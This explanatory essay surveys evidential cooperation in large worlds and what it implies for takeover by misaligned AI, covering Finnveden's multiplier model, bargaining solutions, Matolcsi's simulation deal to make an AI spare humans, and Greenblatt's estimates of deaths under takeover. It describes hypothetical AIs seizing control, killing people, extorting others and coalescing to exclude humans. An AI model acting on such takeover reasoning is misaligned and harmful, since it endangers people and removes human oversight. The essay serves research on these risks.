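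None of these changes requires humans to know what distant agents want. An AI without spite is better for almost anyone it deals with, and an ECL-sympathetic AI could work out for itself which values to help. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* similarly suggests that if we build AGI at all, it may be important to make it cooperative towards other value systems, whether or not it is aligned.

Developers might not be able to instil such traits in an AI that they had failed to align. The EA Forum essay *AI things that are perhaps as important as human controlled* argues that some traits with morally good results might be about as easy to train as obedience. Developers could then aim for several desirable traits, including obedience, and hope to instil at least one.

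### Which changes would be good?

When the aim is to benefit distant misaligned AIs in particular, Finnveden is unsure which changes would do more good than harm. One difficulty is that nobody knows what those AIs value. Those that accept ECL may also have different values from misaligned AIs in general. If we chose a goal for their sake, they might not care about it, or it might get in their way.

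The same change can also affect humans and distant AIs in opposite ways. Making a misaligned AI more competent at pursuing its goals may benefit distant AIs with similar goals, but it could make the AI more likely to take over here. Making an AI ECL-sympathetic might lead it to treat humans better, but might also lead to the premature commitments that worry Finnveden. Treutlein similarly warns that promoting ECL could worsen other risks from advanced AI.

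In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed an approach that doesn't require humans to know distant values. In this "Hail Mary" approach, people who can't specify human values give their AI the goal of doing what superintelligences elsewhere would want, and the AI has to work out what that is. Bostrom hoped that some of those superintelligences would have values humans find acceptable, because their makers succeeded at alignment.

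Bostrom's "value porosity" means giving an AI values that others can satisfy with few resources, so that distant superintelligences can influence its behaviour while giving up little. In Finnveden's condition, this gives anyone who wants to help the AI more leverage. Finnveden lists it as a possible way to make an AI's dealings with others go especially well.

### Which deal would they choose?

Finnveden's condition can be used to check whether a mutually beneficial deal exists, but there are usually many. In the dollar example, Bob could send anything between $2 and $2.50. Finnveden thinks $2.33 may be the most natural choice because it gives both sides equal gains. But a human and a paperclip maximiser have no common unit for comparing their gains.

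Treutlein therefore treats ECL as a bargaining problem, even though nobody bargains. He thinks a natural choice might be the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of everyone's gains over having no deal and doesn't depend on the units of utility. In the dollar example, Bob would send $2.25, giving him an expected gain of 25 cents and Alice 12.5 cents, so two reasonable principles lead to different deals even in this simple case.

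Treutlein argues for the Nash solution because it follows from a few plausible axioms and because economists on Earth have already found it, so reasoners elsewhere may find it too. He says this is a judgement about what is psychologically plausible, and that he hasn't derived it from game theory. He rejects Oesterheld's suggestion to rescale everyone's utilities to the same variance and then maximise the sum. In one of Treutlein's examples, this takes one unit from one player to give three to the other, and the first player gets nothing back, so a player who could foresee this wouldn't take part.

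The Nash solution also requires a baseline for what would happen without a deal. The obvious baseline is that everyone pursues their own values. In ordinary bargaining theory, players can also pressure each other by choosing what they would do without a deal, and this changes the outcome. Treutlein thinks such threats should matter less in ECL, where nobody makes them explicitly, but he leaves the choice of baseline open.

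### Leaving someone out

With more than two parties, some may do better by excluding the others. Finnveden gives an example with two partners and an outsider. Each partner has a button that costs them $1, takes $1 from the outsider, and gives the other partner $3. The outsider has a button that costs them $1 and gives each partner $1. All three can also send each other money.

If only the partners press their buttons, each of them gains $2 and the outsider loses $2. If all three press, each partner gains $3 and the outsider loses $3. The total gain is then $3, too little to give each partner the $2 they could get without the outsider and leave the outsider no worse off than at the start. Finnveden's procedure would recommend a policy that benefits all three. But each partner can reason that if they cooperate only with the other partner, the other will probably do the same, and both will be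 better off. Finnveden thinks this outcome is more likely, and counts the example as a case where the procedure gets the wrong answer.

The outsider might still have a reason to help. If the partners are going to cooperate anyway, pressing the button could be evidence that they will send some money in return, so the outsider might lose only $1.50 instead of $2. Finnveden doesn't know whether the outsider could reasonably believe this.

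Treutlein finds a related problem with the Nash solution. In one of his games, three players get 3 units each without a deal. Two of them can guarantee themselves 5 each by cooperating with each other, while the third can do little for anyone. The Nash solution gives the first two about 4.33 each and the third 5.67, so the first two would get more by leaving the third out.

Either humans or AIs could be left out of a deal. If pre-AGI civilisations can do little for misaligned AIs, those AIs may prefer to cooperate with each other. If evolved civilisations cooperate to keep control of the AIs they build, AIs with other values end up with fewer resources. The civilisations would have to compensate those AIs for that loss to bring them into the deal, and might prefer to cooperate without them.

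## Does this cooperation make an AI takeover less bad?

If a misaligned AI takes over on Earth, humans lose nearly all say over what happens in the reachable universe. Finnveden gives three reasons why evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) might make a takeover less bad. The AI might spare humans because distant agents want it to. It might trade with distant civilisations whose values we share or that we have reason to help. Or satisfying the AI's values might be worth something to us, if distant AIs share those values and ECL gives us a reason to help those AIs.

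All three depend on the AI having universe-wide values and being ECL-sympathetic. Finnveden warns that AIs might lack both traits by default.

### Would the AI spare humanity?

ECL would protect humans only if some distant agents specifically wanted AIs to preserve pre-AGI civilisations. If those agents just wanted more happiness, an AI could probably create it with fewer resources by making happy minds of its own design.

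An AI could spare humans while giving up very little. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, guesses that keeping people alive would delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month. The AI would probably lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Greenblatt thinks it about 85 per cent likely that an AI that had taken over would have at least a slight motivation to spare humans. ECL is one possible source of that motivation. Others include the AI's own preferences, acausal trade, the possibility that the AI is in a simulation, and ordinary trade with aliens it meets.

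Greenblatt still expects about half of all people to die if misaligned AIs take over, and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25 per cent. One reason is that killing many people might help the AIs win, and a slight preference for keeping them alive wouldn't outweigh that advantage.

A commenter objected that a billionth of the reachable resources could be an entire galaxy. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of her fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI that values each additional galaxy as much as the last might never preserve Earth. Greenblatt replied that by a slight motivation he means a willingness to give up about a billionth of the resources, which many humans show when they leave others alone even though they lose a little by doing so.

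The same difficulty arises for ECL. If Oesterheld is right that participants should maximise a weighted sum of everyone's values, an AI would preserve Earth only if this added more to the sum than any other use of the same resources. That could be true if many distant agents care far more about saving a civilisation than about adding one more galaxy to the many already used for their other aims.

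### Could distant civilisations pay for us?

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposed a more direct way to give an AI a reason to spare humans. If humanity succeeds in aligning AI, it should later run many simulations of civilisations that are about to build AGI. When an AI takes over in one of these simulations, humanity should give it ten planets in the real universe if it binds itself to leave humans alive and free on Earth, and does so before trying to find out whether it is in a simulation.

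Now suppose an AI takes over on the real Earth and can't tell whether it is in a simulation. By sparing humans, it gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is simulated. If it values planets equally, it should spare them as long as it thinks there is more than a one in eleven chance that it is in such a simulation.

This is a form of acausal trade, but it gives the AI a different reason to cooperate than ECL does. Matolcsi's simulators observe the AI's behaviour and reward it, whereas in ECL the AI's only reason would be the evidence that its choice gives about the choices of agents who reason like it. The simulation trade could therefore work on an AI that has little in common with the people rewarding it, even one that follows causal decision theory or wants only to survive. Matolcsi would run the simulations partly because such AIs might ignore more abstract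 arguments for acausal trade.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had earlier argued that decision theory won't save humanity from a misaligned AI, doubted that anyone could offer such an AI enough to spare us in particular. He argued from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe keeps splitting into branches. Humanity might survive in some branches and compensate the AIs that took over in others. But Soares suspected that our success or failure is already nearly settled, so that if we fail, people like us also fail in almost every other branch where they exist.

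Suppose we would have survived only if 75 quantum events, each with even odds, had all turned out differently. The surviving branches would have about 1/2^75 of the total weight, or one part in 4 × 10^22. An AI that values resources in proportion to the weight of the branch they are in would hardly give up a single star in exchange for everything the survivors had.

Matolcsi and Greenblatt replied that quantum events affect which people are born, which in turn affects whether alignment succeeds. If the existence of one good researcher lowers the chance of takeover by even one in ten billion, over a few decades the share of branches in which humanity survives must be far greater than 1/2^75. Soares agreed that 75 quantum events fifty years ago could very likely have changed the outcome, but he doubted they could now. The further back the branches separated, the less the survivors have in common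 with us, and the more doomed populations they might prefer to rescue instead. Greenblatt acknowledged that trade would be difficult if humanity survived in only one branch in ten billion.

Help could also come from aliens, through a kind of insurance in which civilisations that succeed at alignment give resources to the AIs of those that fail. Greenblatt guessed that evolved life controls about half of all resources, and that a hundred-millionth of an AI's expected resources would be enough to persuade it not to kill everyone. Evolved life could provide this even if it controlled only a thousandth of all resources. Soares objected that failures are probably correlated across civilisations, so the insurance would require a lot of resources, and that distant civilisations would struggle to work out which AIs had taken over and what those AIs wanted.

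Matolcsi later persuaded Soares to drop the last of these objections. Soares accepted that simulators could wait until a species near them was about to build a misaligned AI and use that case as their model. He also accepted that an AI could take a convincing offer even if the simulators hadn't identified it exactly. But he thought the arrangement amounted to an AI selling its creators to nearby aliens, and that what those aliens did with humans would depend largely on their whims.

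Other commenters raised problems with the scheme itself. Lucius Bushnaq said that an AI that took over could run its own simulations that reward young AIs for ignoring humans. Matolcsi answered that the AI would have to offer more than people who are willing to give up several planets in exchange for one Earth, which would be a bad trade for an AI that values all planets equally. The decision theorist Wei Dai doubted that people alive today can commit their distant successors to giving up any planets, since those successors may be utilitarians who would rather fill the ten planets with happy lives.

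The dispute also matters for ECL because it shows that some people want to save civilisations they can't reach. Matolcsi would take the deal, even though he thinks it is a bad one by total utilitarian standards, because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die. But he is mainly concerned with people like those he knows. For ECL to protect us, agents elsewhere would have to have a similar concern for pre-AGI civilisations in general, and the AI would have to regard its choice as evidence about what those agents do.

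Finnveden's recent work is about ordinary deals, in which people offer an AI on Earth something it wants in return for its cooperation. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, the law professor Peter Salib says one reason for such deals is that an AI with no cooperative options can only act uncooperatively.

### How much should we value helping distant civilisations?

Even an AI that killed everyone on Earth could do some good by human standards if it traded with distant civilisations or avoided conflict with them. Finnveden built a simple model to estimate how much ECL should increase the value we place on such benefits to others.

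The model contains a large number, N, of distant civilisations:

- v(i) is our value overlap with civilisation i. It is how much we care about a benefit to that civilisation's values, as a fraction of how much we care about the same benefit to our own.
- f is the average of v(i) over all the civilisations.
- c(i) is our acausal influence on civilisation i.

We can benefit either our own values by x units or the values of a randomly chosen civilisation by 1 unit. Without ECL, the first option is worth x to us and the second is worth f, so we should help the other civilisation if f is greater than x.

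With ECL, we also have to consider what our choice tells us about everyone else's. If we help ourselves, each civilisation i becomes more likely, by c(i), to help itself by x units, which is worth x·v(i) to us. If we help a random civilisation, each civilisation i becomes more likely, by c(i), to do the same, which is worth f to us. Our own contribution is negligible beside the total. Writing Σ for a sum over all N civilisations, we should help others if:

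f · Σc(i) / Σc(i)v(i) > x

Without ECL, the left-hand side was just f. So ECL multiplies the value of helping a random civilisation by Σc(i) / Σc(i)v(i). We can split the numerator into a part weighted by value overlap and a part weighted by the lack of it, which gives:

1 + Σc(i)(1−v(i)) / Σc(i)v(i)

Finnveden then defines a as our average influence on civilisations, weighted by how much their values overlap with ours, and b as our average influence weighted by how much they don't. If every civilisation shared either all of our values or none of them, a would be our average influence on those that share them and b our average influence on the rest. In general, Σc(i)v(i) equals N·f·a, and Σc(i)(1−v(i)) equals N·(1−f)·b. N cancels, and the multiplier becomes:

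1 + ((1−f)/f) · (b/a)

To estimate f, Finnveden considers only evolved civilisations with universe-wide values. He thinks there is a one-third chance he will end up with fairly simple values, such as a form of hedonistic utilitarianism, and guesses that a third of those civilisations would share them. Otherwise he expects to have complex values that depend on the details of human history, and to care about benefits to other civilisations 10 per cent as much as benefits to his own. So f is 1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.1, or about 18 per cent.

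He feels "pretty clueless" about b/a and supposes it is one third. The multiplier is then 1 + (0.82/0.18) × (1/3), or about 2.5. With ECL, he would therefore value a benefit to a random civilisation about 45 per cent as much as the same benefit to his own values, up from 18 per cent without it.

Finnveden calls these numbers terrible, and suspects that with more thought he would end up between 1.5 and 10. As long as we have no more influence on civilisations with different values than on those with ours, the multiplier can't exceed 1/f. It can then reach 10 only if f is 10 per cent or less, which would mean we have very little in common with other civilisations. Even a high multiplier doesn't mean we should care a lot. If f were 1 per cent and b/a were a tenth, the multiplier would be almost 11, but we would value a benefit to a random civilisation only about 11 per cent as much as one to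 our own values.

The model assumes that other civilisations face a similar choice between their own values and everyone's, and that they would gain about as much from our help as we would from theirs. Finnveden thinks this is "a bit shaky" but acceptable for a first attempt. A civilisation we have no influence on drops out of both sums, so the model still works if there are many civilisations whose choices don't match ours.

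The calculation so far leaves out ECL with misaligned AIs. Finnveden thinks including them would at most double the result, because such AIs are probably not much more numerous than evolved civilisations and we have weaker grounds for cooperating with them. If our total influence on AIs is therefore no greater than on evolved civilisations, adding the AIs can at most double Σc(i). It can't reduce Σc(i)v(i), so the multiplier of 2.5 becomes at most 5, even if the AIs share none of our values.

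These multipliers apply to harm as well as benefit. They make a takeover less bad if the AI trades with others, but worse if the AI is spiteful and harms them. So the model gives more reason to influence how a misaligned AI treats others than to worry less about takeover in general.

### Would the AI's own values count for anything?

Humans have some reason to put slightly less effort into preventing a takeover by a misaligned AI if many distant, ECL-sympathetic AIs share its values and human choices are evidence about what those distant AIs choose. Finnveden thinks this effect is minor and unlikely to reduce the value of work on preventing misalignment by more than half.

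Even if random AI values deserved half the weight of our own, which Finnveden takes as a likely upper limit, a takeover would still destroy half the value of the future. Human choices may also provide no evidence about AI choices, in which case the weight is zero. And the argument applies mainly to AIs that have universe-wide values and accept ECL. If, for illustration, one takeover in five involved such an AI and its values deserved half the weight of ours, the average takeover would be 90 per cent as bad as if AI values had no weight.

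Finnveden also points out that ECL makes it less important to prevent human extinction from causes other than AI, such as a pandemic. If humans die out, alien civilisations will eventually settle some of the space that humans would have used, and ECL gives us a reason to value what they do with it. For people who want to protect the long-run future, preventing such extinction is the most obvious alternative to preventing AI takeover. ECL lowers the importance of both, so the effects partly cancel out when people compare them.

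He again expects a minor effect. He once estimated that the space only humans could reach is about a third as large as the space humans would reach before anyone else. He also supposes a one-third chance that intelligence wouldn't evolve again on Earth. On those figures, if humans died out, about a tenth of the space they would have reached first would stay empty. So preventing extinction would keep about a tenth of its value even if we cared about alien values as much as our own, and more than half if we gave alien values half the weight of ours.

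A misaligned AI may occupy space that an extinct species would have left empty for its neighbours. In Finnveden's example, a species shifts resources from preventing extinction to preventing takeover, which lowers its takeover risk by 0.1 per cent and raises its extinction risk by 0.1001 per cent. The species is slightly less likely to survive, but the change could still be worthwhile because in 0.1 per cent of cases its neighbours find empty space instead of an AI.

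### How much value would be left?

In *Eric Neyman's Shortform* on LessWrong, Neyman asked people who work on alignment whether a world under misaligned AI would have any substantial value. Greenblatt replied that such a world would be considerably better than a universe whose resources nobody ever used on a large scale, though probably somewhat worse than leaving the space to aliens. He guessed that "perhaps half" of the value under misaligned AI would come from acausal trade and half from the AI itself being valuable.

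Greenblatt meant half of whatever value such a world has, not half the value of a good future. His estimate covers all acausal trade, including trade in which agents predict each other's choices, so it isn't specific to ECL.

Wei Dai asked why Greenblatt assumed this value was positive. Dai's best guess was that misaligned AI controlling the universe would be worse than nothing, partly because he gives some weight to moral views that focus on suffering. He also worried that such an AI would compete with better civilisations to manipulate vulnerable AIs elsewhere. Greenblatt thought the gains from trade would probably exceed the losses from extortion. He guessed trade might add about 10 per cent of the value of our universe, and that extortion would affect less than 5 per cent of resources, but he called himself "wildly uncertain" about both. If Dai is right, an AI's ability to deal with distant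 agents could make a takeover worse.

How bad a takeover would be also depends on what humans would do if they stayed in control. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt discuss this on a scale from the world of an AI that maximises something worthless to the best achievable future. The bottom of the scale already includes whatever good the AI does through acausal trade. Greenblatt guesses that a broadly democratic, human-controlled world would get only 10 or 20 per cent of the way up, because people would use resources thoughtlessly or disagree about what to do with them. He says that thinking about ECL made him feel somewhat better about the future, but he also estimates that about 0.5 per cent of the resources used across the multiverse go to deliberately optimised suffering.

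Humans who stayed in control could cooperate with distant agents too. If this added as much value to a human-controlled future as to an AI-controlled one, a takeover would be just as bad as before. ECL makes a takeover less bad only if it adds more value, by human standards, to a future controlled by a misaligned AI than to one controlled by humans, or if it gives us reason to value what the AI wants for itself.
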